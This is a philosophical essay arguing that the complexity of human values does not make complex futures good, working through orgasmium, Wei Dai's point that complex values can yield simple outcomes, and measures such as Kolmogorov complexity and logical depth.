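# Complexity and value in arguments about good futures

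## The thesis that value is complex, and the mistaken step from it

The complexity of value is the thesis that no short set of rules captures what people value for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), argued for it in blog posts from 2007 to 2009, and it became a common premise on LessWrong, the discussion site that now hosts those posts. In many arguments about the long-term future, writers start from this thesis, describe a simple future, such as a galaxy filled with copies of one thing, and observe that it would be a terrible waste. They then treat complexity, diversity or richness as the mark of a future that went well.

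That conclusion does not follow. The thesis is about the length of a description of values, not how intricate the world turns out to be. Even if all good futures are complex, many bad ones may be too.

### What the thesis claims

Arguments that value is complex usually start with a list of things people value. The moral philosopher William Frankena compiled one of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, and Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky edited, quotes it in full. It includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fair shares, achievement, freedom, security, adventure, novelty and a good name. The list ends with "etc.", which LessWrong calls the tricky part because it may cover a great many more values. Philosophers use the term *final value* for the value a thing has for its own sake, rather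 than for what it leads to. Money has almost none, but most people think friendship has a good deal.

A list of things people value doesn't show that value is complex, because they might all be means to a single end, which people who hold this view usually say is happiness. The reply on Arbital is to consider how an agent that cared only about happiness would treat freedom. If it could make only small changes to people's lives, it might well give them more freedom, since freer people tend to be a little happier. A powerful agent would instead fill the world with brains fixed at maximum happiness and eliminate freedom. Anyone who objects to the loss of freedom in that world values freedom for its own sake.

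This argument persuades people who mind the loss. A committed hedonist can answer that the feeling of loss is a habit from a world in which freedom was useful, and LessWrong's own page acknowledges that it is coherent to hold that only a few human values matter morally. The thesis is hard to deny as a description of what people care about, but as a claim about what is good it needs a further premise about which of those cares count.

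The thesis uses a measure from computer science called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of a thing. A million zeros have a very low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program does much better than listing the tosses. Most strings are like the coin tosses. There are $2^{8000}$ strings of 1,000 bytes but fewer than $2^{7921}$ programs of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one string in $2^{79}$ can be shortened by even ten bytes. The Arbital entry gives a correct but much weaker bound of 1 in 1,024. Yudkowsky takes this counting argument as a reason to expect every attempt to reduce human values to one elegant principle to fail. Alone it is a weak reason, since human values weren't drawn at random, and Frankena's list is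 stronger evidence. Pure noise also scores very high on this measure, which is one reason other measures of complexity exist.

Read strictly, the thesis might be false. A very small program could in principle re-run evolutionary histories, discard a hundred billion intelligent species, and keep one that resembled humanity, thereby specifying human values in very few symbols. Arbital allows for this case and restricts the claim to methods that are workable and morally acceptable, which that program would not be.

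In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky complains of meeting one person after another with a single, amazingly simple goal that would supposedly make a superintelligent machine safe. He used the complexity of value to argue that any such goal misses most of what people care about. His best-known illustration, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), is a mindless device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies, by any physically possible route. The user's mother is inside a burning building, so he asks the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new condition rules out one bad way of moving her, but his judgement of what is bad depends on everything he cares about, including her life, her health, her state of mind and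 even the family dog. In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky added that the argument concerns how much one has to put into a machine to make it *want* the right things, and was never a claim that a machine could not understand or predict human values. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) recommends that the machine learn those values in detail from people.

The complexity thesis usually appears alongside a second thesis, fragility of value, which is the claim that losing even a small part of the specification can lose nearly all of the value. LessWrong compares it to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect the caller to somebody 90 percent like her friend. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky describes a mind with almost all of human values, but without boredom, that spends the rest of time replaying a single excellent experience. Another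 mind, which lacks only the value of subjective experience, goes on making genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He grants that not every omission would lose so much, and he is not sure that the second mind is possible. But a universe of endless discovery need not be simple at all, and he still considers it no better than nothing if nobody is there to experience it.

Fun theory is Yudkowsky's account of what would keep a very long future worth living. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* describes it as the study of how to design for fun in a future society, where fun includes challenge, learning, love and much else.

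### Orgasmium and the simple optimised future

The standard example of a future gone wrong through simplicity is *orgasmium*, imagined matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and nothing else. Many writers call it *hedonium*, a word that EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. The quotation page *Hedonium* has a 2014 passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how an AI with pleasure as its only goal would make it. To get the most pleasure from its resources, the AI would leave out everything pleasure doesn't require, including memory, perception, planning and language. It might keep only the reward circuitry, in a coarse simulation, with many minds sharing most of the same machinery.

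Orgasmium is one example of what can be called a *simple optimised future*, in which nearly all resources go to copies of one pattern that scores best on one goal. Another is the paperclip universe, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into them.

If the paperclip universe and orgasmium are both bad, they are bad for different reasons. A *welfare subject* is a being for whom things can go well or badly, such as a dog. *Valence* is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. The paperclip universe has no welfare subjects (unless the machine is one), so nothing there goes well for anyone. Orgasmium, if the little pattern feels anything, is full of welfare subjects whose experience has the best possible valence. Its critics object that it lacks nearly everything else on Frankena's list, but according to LessWrong, some of the people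 who expect a happiness-maximising AI to produce hedonium think this would be a good thing.

In the paperclip case, the lack of anyone to benefit completely explains the loss, and making the paperclips more varied would not help. So "it was too simple" is a doubtful explanation of what went wrong, even before any question of logic arises.

### Where the argument goes wrong

Laid out in premises, the argument from the complexity of value to the goodness of complexity looks like this:

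1. What people value for its own sake does not compress into a few simple rules.
2. So simple optimised futures are bad.
3. So good futures are complex.
4. So complex futures are good.

The move from 1 to 2 also needs fragility, since otherwise a goal that covered one value in twenty might still deliver a twentieth of what matters. The move from 2 to 3 extends a claim about simple *optimised* futures to all simple futures. Also, as Wei Dai argued in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), complex values can lead to a simple future. Even if both moves are granted, the move from 3 to 4 is invalid. "Every good future is complex" can be true while "every complex future is good" is false, because the first leaves open how many bad futures are also complex. Line 2 doesn't help, because even in its widest form, "every simple future is bad", it is only the contrapositive of line 3 and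 doesn't settle which complex futures are good.

The same is true of diets. People who live only on white rice fall ill, as do most people who live on any other single food. Healthy diets are therefore varied, but a varied diet can still be unhealthy, as a diet of forty kinds of sweets would be. Variety tends to accompany health because the body needs a range of nutrients and most single foods lack some of them.

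LessWrong's phone number analogy fits even better. The friend's number has ten digits, so no three-digit number will reach her, but dialing ten digits at random will almost certainly fail too.

The mistake comes naturally to people who are thinking hard about wireheading (feeding a brain pleasure directly, by wire) or about paperclips, even though it looks silly when stated baldly. In the LessWrong post *complexity based moral values* (2012), Dmytry suggested that much of common-sense morality rests on an intuitive notion of complexity, and reported being revolted by the simplicity and banality of wireheading. One commenter answered that people want each other to be happy for *specific* reasons, which happen not to be simple. They want a friend to be happy because she enjoys a painting, not because the numbers of red and black cars on her way to work have a prime as their greatest common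 divisor. Dmytry objected that the rule about cars is far simpler than the image recognition that goes into enjoying a painting. He was right about the example, but the commenter's point still holds, because one could make the rule about cars as elaborate as one liked and nobody would care about it any more than before.

Another commenter suggested that complexity relates to morality as consistency relates to truth. If all of a person's beliefs are correct, they will be consistent, but someone who tries to make her beliefs consistent may do it by changing a true belief to fit a false one. Similarly, human values are complex because of what they happen to be, and a person who aims directly at complexity has no guarantee of ending up with any of them.

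Sometimes the mistaken step relies on the word "interesting". In the discussion of *Value is Fragile*, under the heading *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one reader asked how a paperclip maximiser could be dull if it had mastered nanotechnology, space travel, fusion and the dismantling of planets. Perhaps it would not be dull. A second reader in the thread had also supposed that paperclip maximisers scattered across the galaxies might be quite interesting, but asked "so what?", which is the better question.

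Yudkowsky had encountered an even bolder form of this step, a proposal to make complexity the goal of a superintelligence. In *Fake Utility Functions*, he asks the proposer about a mother's love for her children, and the proposer replies that the machine will see how complicated the relationship is and therefore encourage it. Yudkowsky argues that someone who really valued complexity would defend the love by pointing to the complexity it adds, and would stop caring about the love if it became simpler. The proposer instead recommends complexity because he thinks it will bring love, so he values love and merely hopes that complexity is a way to get it.

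### Three claims about complexity

Someone who gives up line 4 may still want to keep part of it, and "complexity is good" can mean at least three different claims. Let $V(w)$ be how good a future $w$ is, with zero dividing good from bad, and let $C(w)$ be how complex it is on some agreed measure.

| Claim | In symbols | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficiency**: a future is good if it is complex enough | For some level $c$, $C(w) \geq c$ implies $V(w) > 0$ | Bad or worthless futures above every level, however high |
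| **Contribution**: more complexity makes any future better, other things equal | If $w$ and $w'$ differ only in complexity and $C(w) > C(w')$, then $V(w) > V(w')$ | One such pair in which the more complex future is no better |
| **Necessity**: no future can be very good unless it is complex | For some level $c$ and some high value $v$, $V(w) \geq v$ implies $C(w) \geq c$ | Very good futures that are simple |

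Each claim needs its own test, because evidence against one is often not evidence against the others. A complex world full of misery counts against the sufficiency claim, but a defender of the contribution claim can reply that a monotonous world with the same amount of misery would be even worse. Refuting the contribution claim requires comparing two futures that differ only in complexity. Such pairs are hard to construct, because adding variety to a world nearly always adds or removes something that people value for other reasons.

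Orgasmium bears mainly on the claim that a very good future must be complex. The EA Forum post *illusionists should try to build hedonium* comes close to rejecting that claim. Its author thinks that some forms of hedonium could be very simple, and sees no reason to assume that basic value requires complexity. Rejecting the claim outright also requires the premise that enough basic value adds up to a very good future, which people who recoil from orgasmium dispute. They may be right. But someone can find orgasmium dreadful, conclude that a very good future must be complex, and still have no reason to believe that a complex future would be any good.

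## Fixing the measure: what counts as complex, and what scores high

The sufficiency, contribution and necessity claims all require an agreed measure of how complex a future is, and there isn't one. Computer scientists, physicists and ecologists have built measures for their own purposes, and these rank the same worlds differently. Charles Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, imagines a substitute Earth on which every accident of history came from a deterministic generator of random-looking numbers. A short program could reproduce that planet's animals and cities, so they would have very little Kolmogorov complexity. On Bennett's preferred measure, logical depth, they would score about the same as if real chance had produced them. If Kolmogorov complexity made the Earth valuable, the substitute would be nearly worthless, although its inhabitants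 could have lives as good as anyone's.

### Five measures besides Kolmogorov complexity

*Shannon entropy* measures how unpredictable a source is. If a source produces items of kind $i$ with probability $p_i$, its entropy in bits per item is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Entropy is a property of a source, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a single object. To give a single object an entropy, one has to cut it into pieces and treat their frequencies as probabilities, and the result depends on how one cuts it. The string 010101... has one bit of entropy per piece if cut into single digits and none if cut into pairs. Bennett explains in *Complexity in the Universe* that, for sources that are easy to describe, the average Kolmogorov complexity of the outputs is close to the source's entropy.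 He therefore regards Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of randomness.

The *effective number of kinds* turns entropy into a count:

$$D = 2^H = \prod_i p_i^{-p_i}$$

Ten equally common kinds give $D = 10$. If one kind makes up 91 percent of the total and nine others make up 1 percent each, $D$ is only about 1.65, because nearly everything is the same kind. Ecologists use $D$ to compare the species in different forests. It is probably the closest of these measures to what people mean by diversity, though somebody still has to decide what counts as a kind.

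*Effective complexity* is an attempt to leave the randomness out. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd (2004), in *Effective Complexity*, define it as the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, make this exact by imagining a scientist who wants a theory to explain some data $x$. A theory here is a probability distribution $\mathbb{E}$ over possible data, and its total information is

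$$\Sigma(\mathbb{E}) = K(\mathbb{E}) + H(\mathbb{E})$$

which adds the length of the theory's shortest description to the uncertainty it leaves. The scientist keeps only theories that make $x$ a typical outcome and whose total information is at most slightly above $K(x)$. Among those, she picks the one with the shortest description, and the length of that description is the effective complexity of $x$. For a long run of coin flips she would pick "a fair coin, tossed this many times", which takes hardly any space. Ay and colleagues prove that all incompressible strings are effectively simple in this sense.

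Values can enter a measure of complexity through its definition. Gell-Mann and Lloyd contrast regularities with features that are "treated as random or incidental", and someone has to decide which features are which. An ornithologist and a cook would sort the features of a chicken differently. If someone counts as regularities only the features that people care about, her measure may track value quite well, but only because she built those values into the definition.

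*Logical depth* measures computing time. Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed it in 1988, based on the idea that organised things contain evidence of a long history. The simplest version is the running time of the shortest program that outputs the object. This version is fragile because a program only a few bits longer might run far faster. Bennett revised the definition to allow for programs that are nearly the shortest, and *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) lists his drafts. In the form he gave in 2012, an object is $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than $d$ steps is compressible by at least $s$ bits. A compressible program contains redundant material, so any quick explanation of a deep object has to assume at least $s$ bits of coincidence.

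The choice of $s$ can greatly change a string's depth. In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) construct an infinite sequence of strings whose depth grows faster than any computable function. If they allow one more bit of compressibility, the depth of the same strings becomes computable. Anyone ranking futures by depth would need to state and justify their choice of $s$.

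The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by *energy rate density*, the energy that flows through a system each second divided by the system's mass. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so it scores about 14 watts per kilogram, far above the Sun's 0.0002. A hair dryer scores about 3,000. In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye propose an ethics based on logical depth. They object that a painting would have no complexity on Chaisson's measure, because no energy flows through it. They also point out that a modern microprocessor does about a million times as many operations per unit of energy as one from forty years earlier, an advance that a measure based only on energy does not capture.

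### Four strings of the same length

The disagreements are easiest to see on four strings, each 256,000 bits (32,000 bytes) long. The first is all zeros, the second records coin flips, and the third is a passage of about 5,500 words from an English novel. The fourth is made with a hash function, a fixed procedure that scrambles any input into a random-looking output, here 256 bits long. A program starts from zero, repeatedly applies the function to its own output, and records every millionth value until it has 1,000 of them.

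| | Zeros | Coin flips | Novel | Hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kolmogorov complexity** | Tiny | About 256,000 bits | Under 100,000 bits | A few thousand bits |
| **Entropy per byte** | 0 bits | Nearly 8 bits | About 4.4 bits | Nearly 8 bits |
| **Effective number of byte values** | 1 | About 255 | About 21 | About 255 |
| **Effective complexity** | Tiny | Tiny | Depends on what counts as incidental | At most a few thousand bits |
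| **Logical depth** | Little more than printing time | Little more than printing time | Probably very great | About a billion hash steps, if no shortcut exists |

The figures for the novel are rough estimates. Energy rate density is missing because it depends on the device that holds the string. All four strings would score zero if they were stored on a memory stick in a drawer.

Of the four, most people would save only the novel from a fire. Yet it scores lower than the coin flips on Kolmogorov complexity, entropy and the effective number of byte values. Counting 32-byte pieces instead of single bytes gives the novel, the coin flips and the hashes the same effective number, 1,000, because no piece is likely to repeat. Depth comes closest to matching most people's judgement. A page of English is hard to explain without a long evolution of animals that talk, and Bennett argues that even a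 small fragment can contain evidence of the whole history behind it.

But the hashes are deep too. The program that generates them needs only the hash function and a loop, and as far as anyone knows it has to take the billion steps one after another. A faster program could store some of the values in advance. Each stored value adds 256 bits and saves a million steps, so cutting the work in half takes 500 stored values, or 128,000 bits. Those bits are unnecessary, because the short program produces the same string without them. In Bennett's terms, the string is about half a billion steps deep with roughly 128,000 bits of significance. This assumes that the hash function has no shortcut, which nobody has proved.

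That is a fairly high score for a string that matters to nobody, and changing "a million" to "a billion" in the program would make it a thousand times deeper without making it matter to anyone. The hashes are also effectively simple, because the theory "exactly this string" takes only a few thousand bits to state and leaves no uncertainty. Ay and colleagues prove that any string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must be astronomically deep, but a string can evidently be quite deep without being effectively complex.

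Bitcoin's blockchain is a real case of the same kind. It is a public record of payments that computers secure by enormous amounts of hashing, and Vidal and Delahaye give it as an example of great logical depth. The hashing is useful to people who own bitcoins because it makes the record hard to forge, but the same amount of hashing with no payments attached would only produce heat.

The scores depend on the computer that runs the programs, so they may not be facts about the strings themselves. At the conference where Bennett presented *Complexity in the Universe*, a participant asked him about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". He answered that even if someone made it the standard, Kolmogorov complexities would shift by no more than a constant, the information content of the genome. That shift would be large for a short string but negligible for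 a planet. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) argues further that a thing's complexity is a product of the vocabulary used to describe it. He proves that with no restriction on vocabulary, every behaviour has an equally simple description. His proof relies on a vocabulary with a single term for every possible fact, which no finite being could learn. Still, anyone who calls one future more complex than another should give some account of the language used to describe them.

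### Whether the digits of pi are deep

Vidal and Delahaye also say that the first million digits of pi have large logical depth. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) makes the milder claim that pi's binary digits are not shallow, because a short program needs non-negligible time to produce them.

Pi is a poor example because its digits are quick to compute. Since the 1970s mathematicians have known methods that compute $n$ digits in a time that grows only slightly faster than $n$, by a few powers of $\log n$. A laptop computes the first million digits in about a second. The first 256,000 bits of pi, about 77,000 decimal digits, take a small fraction of a second, while the hashes take minutes.

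The shortest program for pi may well be slow, since many formulas that fit on one line converge slowly. But the measure also allows programs that are nearly the shortest, and a fast method takes perhaps a few thousand bits more to write down. At any significance level above that difference, the depth of the digits is at most the fast method's running time. The digits take longer to compute than a string of zeros, but not by enough to make pi a good example of organised complexity.

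Bennett himself was more careful, writing that the *second* million digits might be deep but that this was unproven. The fast methods compute those digits quickly too. A better candidate is a stretch of binary digits starting after the first $10^{18}$. The starting point takes only a few symbols to specify, but every known method needs time that grows at least in proportion to the distance, though someone may find a faster one. Bennett explains that, in general, one can prove with exponential effort that an object is deep, but cannot prove that it is shallow.

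### What deep things are worth

Depth seems to fit nature better than the example of hash strings suggests. In *Measuring Complexity*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (1994) compares a hot gas with the DNA of a California condor. Both take many bits to describe. The gas is shallow because the process that made it favored no particular arrangement and could easily make another like it. The condor's DNA is deep because evolution took several million years to separate it from the DNA of a vast number of unsuccessful birds.

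So far, depth matches most people's views about what is worth protecting. Szabo then compares the condor with a cow, which is about as deep. Since a billion other cows carry much the same DNA, one cow has far fewer deep bits of its own, and the last condor would cost much more to replace. But the cow is more useful to anyone who needs a meal or a jacket. Szabo concludes that depth sometimes goes along with value but objectively measures cost. He compares the step from cost to value with Marx's labour theory of value, which holds that a product's value comes from the labour needed to make it. The hashes are the clearest example of that mistake, since they take a billion steps to produce and have no use.

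Bennett found a beer-can pull-tab on the ground outside the conference hotel. He called it "trivial and worthless" but argued that it was very deep, because nothing except a long biological evolution could plausibly have produced it. When someone asked how it compared with the Alhambra, he said the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much".

Another participant asked about a culture of bacteria after the bacteria have died. Bennett said it is probably still pretty deep immediately afterwards, and becomes shallow once everything has decayed into carbon dioxide, water and so on. The same must be true of people. If everyone died, the cities, libraries and bodies would still contain nearly all their evidence of a long history the next morning, so the depth of the world would hardly have changed.

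### Turning every good experience into a bad one

Switching to another measure probably would not avoid these cases, because all of these measures depend only on physical or mathematical structure. None of their formulas has a term for how anyone's life is going.

Take a complete description $w$ of a flourishing civilization. Suppose that a short rule $r$ turns every good experience in it into an equally bad one, changing as little else as possible, and that another short rule undoes the change. To output the reversed world $r(w)$, a program can first output $w$ and then apply the rule, so

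$$K(r(w)) \leq K(w) + \ell + k$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the longer of the two rules and $k$ is a small constant for joining the programs together. Since the second rule recovers $w$ from $r(w)$, the same inequality holds in the other direction, and therefore

$$|K(r(w)) - K(w)| \leq \ell + k$$

If the civilization takes $10^{40}$ bits to describe and the rules take a million, the difference is far too small to notice.

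The reversal does not change the effective number of kinds, because it replaces each kind with another that has the same share, and the formula contains only proportions. Ten equally common joys score 10, and so do ten equally common torments. A world with all twenty in equal parts scores 20, so someone who cared only about variety should want to add the torments to the joys.

Entropy stays the same for the same reason. Effective complexity barely changes, because applying the rule to a good theory of the original world gives a theory of the reversed world that leaves just as much uncertainty and is at most slightly longer. (The allowance for total information may have to grow by a similar amount.) Bennett proves that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result he calls the slow growth law. So if both rules run quickly, neither world can be much deeper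 than the other. Energy rate density depends on the physics of the minds involved, but there is no obvious reason why a mind in agony would use less power than a mind in bliss.

This refutes the sufficiency claim on any of these measures, however high the required level of complexity. If a flourishing civilization exceeds that level by a comfortable margin, its reversed counterpart exceeds it too, and the counterpart is terrible. The argument does not refute the contribution claim, which compares worlds that differ in complexity, because these two are almost equally complex. It does not refute the necessity claim either, because that claim concerns only very good worlds.

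The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that how an experience feels depends on its structure in a way that a fairly short rule can reverse. In the easiest case, each mind has a single signal whose sign determines whether its experience is pleasant or unpleasant, and the rule multiplies that signal by $-1$. Real minds are surely not that simple. Pain makes animals pull away and pleasure makes them approach, so if only the signal were reversed, people would avoid food and each other, and their civilization would soon collapse. The rule would also have to change how feelings lead to action, so that people did out of dread what they now do for pleasure. That might take a long rule, but it need not get longer as the population grows, because people share most of their design and a rule written for that design would cover everyone.

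The assumption could be false because valence does not depend on describable structure at all, so that the same structure could feel wonderful or horrible. A joyful world and an agonised one could then have identical descriptions and the same score on every measure, which is even worse for the sufficiency claim.

Or perhaps valence does depend on structure, but so intricately that each experience needs its own instructions for reversal. Then $\ell$ could be as large as the description of the world, and Kolmogorov complexity might change a great deal, as easily up as down. To save the sufficiency claim, a defender would need to show that good experiences contain so much more structure than bad ones that no world of suffering could reach the required complexity. None of the measures gives any reason to believe this, and some theories of pleasure suggest the opposite. If pleasure consists in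 a kind of harmony in the brain, for example, descriptions of blissful experiences should compress fairly well.

The result about the effective number of kinds requires only that each kind of joy can be paired with a different kind of torment. The rule for pairing them can be any length, even if it is just a list of the pairs. Even if a few kinds of joy had no counterpart, a world with only torments could still reach any level of diversity, unless the number of kinds of torment is limited, and nobody has given a reason to expect that.

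## Separating complex values from complex outcomes

In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, accepts that human values are complex but denies that agents who inherit all of them must create a future that reflects their complexity. People who judge a future by its complexity often assume instead that complex values produce complex futures, and also that simple values produce simple ones.

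His example is an alien who has all the values of a typical human and also wants to fill the universe with orgasmium, which he cares about orders of magnitude more than any of his other goals. As long as he has no way to do this, he is hard to tell apart from a normal human. But if he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, almost everything becomes orgasmium. His values would take slightly longer to describe than human values, because he has one more, but the future he wants is about as simple as a future can be.

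Dai designed the alien to make the point, so the example shows only that complex values *can* lead to a simple future. He thought something similar might be true of people. Most things people want stop absorbing resources fairly early. Someone with a galaxy at her disposal would soon have all the food, comfort and concerts she could use. If only a few values *scale*, meaning that they keep yielding more however many resources go into them, those few will determine what happens to nearly all of the universe. Dai wasn't sure whether human values are like this. He said that people with perfect knowledge of their own preferences would already know, and could picture the future they would choose.

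Dai had a practical reason to care about this, since extracting the full set of human values from people and putting it into an AI is difficult and dangerous. If only a few values scale, programmers might write those few by hand and still get people almost everything they want. Whether that is wise depends on how the value lost by leaving out the rest compares with the expected loss from extraction mistakes. Dai hesitated to publish the idea because he thought underestimating the complexity of human values was arguably the greater danger.

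### Which values scale

One commenter listed human values that might scale: safety, having descendants, power, living longer, being first, exploration and compassion for other beings. Some of these can use unlimited resources without yielding unlimited value. For example, two rivals who both want to be first could each spend a galaxy competing, and one of them would still come second. Another commenter suggested that curiosity can grow endlessly, to the point where people would give up their individuality to compute more efficiently.

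Compassion is a good candidate if value adds up across individuals. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) explains that if the value of a world is the sum of what each individual contributes, the importance of helping people grows in proportion to their number. Some philosophers reject that premise, and Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes William MacAskill's view that each further copy of the same kind of life adds less value than the last.

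### Dividing a million units among five goods

A small example shows how lopsided the result can be. Suppose there are 1,000,000 units of resources and five goods. Each of the first four, when it gets $x$ units, is worth

$$100\,(1 - e^{-x/10})$$

points. The first ten units yield 63 points, and no amount yields more than 100. The fifth good is worth $0.01x$, so every unit adds a hundredth of a point, forever.

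The total is highest when each unit goes to the good where it adds the most. The next unit spent on one of the first four goods adds about $10e^{-x/10}$ points, which falls to 0.01 when $x = 10 \ln 1000$, or about 69. So each of the four gets about 69 units, and the fifth gets the remaining 999,724, or 99.97 percent of all the units.

An owner with fewer than about 276 units in total would spend none of them on the fifth good, so anyone who watched her spend a hundred would have no idea that she valued it. A person could therefore resemble Dai's alien without having any overwhelming desire. She needs only a weak preference that never runs out, and she might not know she has it.

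The total is about 10,397 points, of which 9,997 come from the fifth good. If programmers built an AI that cared only about the fifth good, they would get 10,000 points and lose less than 4 percent of the total. Trying to capture all five goods would be better only if the chance of failing completely were below about 4 percent. In this case Dai's shortcut looks attractive.

But a good can absorb nearly all the resources without supplying most of the value. If the fifth good is worth only 0.0001 points per unit, each of the other four gets 115 units and the fifth still gets 99.95 percent of the resources. It supplies about 100 points out of 500, so an AI that cared only about the fifth good would lose four-fifths of the value. With a thousand times more resources, the fifth good would again supply most of the value, because its value grows in proportion to the resources it gets. Dai's shortcut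 therefore depends on how the size of the universe compares with the weight of the values that scale, and nobody has measured either in points.

Dai also notes that his argument assumes values add. If a value that doesn't scale multiplies one that does, he says, the AI would need both. The table compares adding with two ways of multiplying. Its last column gives the share of total value lost if programmers leave one of the first four goods out of the AI's goal.

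| How the goods combine | Each of the first four gets | The fifth gets | Lost by omitting one of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum**, fifth worth $0.01x$ | 69 units | 99.97% | About 1% |
| **Sum**, fifth worth $0.0001x$ | 115 units | 99.95% | About 20% |
| **Product of the five worths** | 115 units | 99.95% | Everything |
| **Product of the five amounts**, equal exponents | 200,000 units | 20% | Everything |

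Multiplying the amounts gives a balanced future in the last row, as people often expect. But it also removes the ceiling on the first four goods, since doubling any one of them now always doubles the total. If the ceilings stay and only the worths are multiplied, the universe is as lopsided as before, but every good becomes indispensable, including those that occupy a few parts in ten thousand.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) say the value of the future may well be determined by multiplying together factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03, because a low score on any one factor makes the whole product low. If they are right, hand-coding a few values would be a terrible plan, even if nearly all resources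 would end up being devoted to those values.

It also matters whether the values of different goods are multiplied together across the whole universe or within each life. In the first case, one great library might be enough for a galaxy. But if pleasure only counts in a life that also has freedom, every additional life needs its own freedom.

A commenter on Dai's post objected to listing values separately. The commenter argued that people see separate "values" only because they perceive their own preferences vaguely, and that some values govern how the others should fit together, so they can't be split cleanly into a sum or a product. That is probably true of actual people, and it makes hand-coding a few values much riskier. It doesn't refute Dai's main claim, because the alien could still exist, with complex values and a preference for a simple universe.

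### When a lopsided future is also a simple one

Giving 99.97 percent of everything to one good makes the outcome simple only if that good is itself one repeated pattern, as orgasmium is. If the fifth good were instead the discovery of new mathematics, nearly the whole universe would go to mathematics, but hardly any two parts of it would be alike. Dai himself points out that even a universe shaped by a few simple values need not be mostly simple.

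Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views on which value grows in proportion to resources and each parcel of resources, at some large enough scale, contributes independently of the others. On such a view, some arrangement of resources yields the most value per unit, so the best possible future repeats that arrangement as many times as resources allow. The arrangement might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or a planet with a history that lasts an epoch.

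The argument for repetition depends mainly on the assumption that each planet's value is independent of what happens on the others. The value of mathematical discovery might grow without limit, but there is little reason to repeat a discovery, because proving the same theorem again adds little. What one planet contributes therefore depends on what the others have already proved.

Even a repeated planet may not count as simple. Describing a billion identical planets takes about 30 more bits than describing one, to specify the number of copies, if we ignore where each copy is. The effective number of kinds of planet would be 1, but the Kolmogorov complexity would be about that of a single planet, which could be enormous.

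### Short goals with intricate results

In the comments on Dai's post, one reader argued that people on LessWrong more often make the opposite mistake of assuming that a complex outcome must have come from complex values. He gave two simple goals as counterexamples. "Winning games of Go" has led to elaborate Go-playing programs, and "trying to have as many offspring as possible" leads to immense diversity. He also mentioned the r-pentomino, a five-cell pattern that takes more than a thousand steps to settle down in the Game of Life, a grid on which cells switch on and off according to a very short rule.

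He then said he couldn't see how anyone could call it simple to fill the universe with orgasmium. Doing so would require travel between galaxies, molecular nanotechnology, control of nuclear fusion and the conquest of any civilization that got in the way.

Another commenter asked whether he meant Kolmogorov complexity, and he said that it would do. This turned out to be a poor choice for his side, because there is a limit on how complex the best outcome can be in that sense. Suppose that $S$ is a finite set of possible outcomes and $U$ is a goal that gives each of them a score. A program can contain a description of $S$ and a description of $U$, go through the outcomes one at a time, score each one, and print the one with the highest score. Since that program outputs the best outcome $o^*$,

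$$K(o^*) \leq K(U) + K(S) + c$$

where the constant $c$ covers the instructions for searching and for choosing the first outcome on the list if several tie. The program may need longer than the age of the universe to finish, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time.

The rules of Go fit on a page, and a program that plays perfectly by checking every possible continuation would be only slightly longer. No computer could finish running it, because the full-sized board has about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions. Perfect play is therefore easy to describe, but it is logically deep if no shortcut exists.

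The reader who brought up Go was right that a goal with a short description can have intricate results, but his opponents were right that those results can also have short descriptions. He soon conceded that the r-pentomino was a bad example of high Kolmogorov complexity.

He still defended his point about the galaxies. He pointed out that finding a root of $\sin(x)$ is a simple problem with many complex solutions, because any integer multiple of $\pi$ works, including $\pi$ times a random billion-digit integer. His opponent, who had claimed that simple problems never have complex solutions, retreated to the claim that no simple problem has *only* complex solutions (zero is also a root of $\sin(x)$).

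The four-colour theorem was a more serious challenge. It is short to state (four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ), but all its known proofs are very long. As before, a short program can check every possible proof in order of length and print the first valid one. That proof therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, however long it is.

### What the bound leaves open

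The bound limits how much complexity the goal can add to that of the circumstances. If $S$ contains only the futures that someone could reach from a particular starting point, describing $S$ may require describing that starting point, down to the position of every star. The reader who defended the galaxies made this point when he said that the bits describing a real galaxy-conquering civilization would come from the galaxy.

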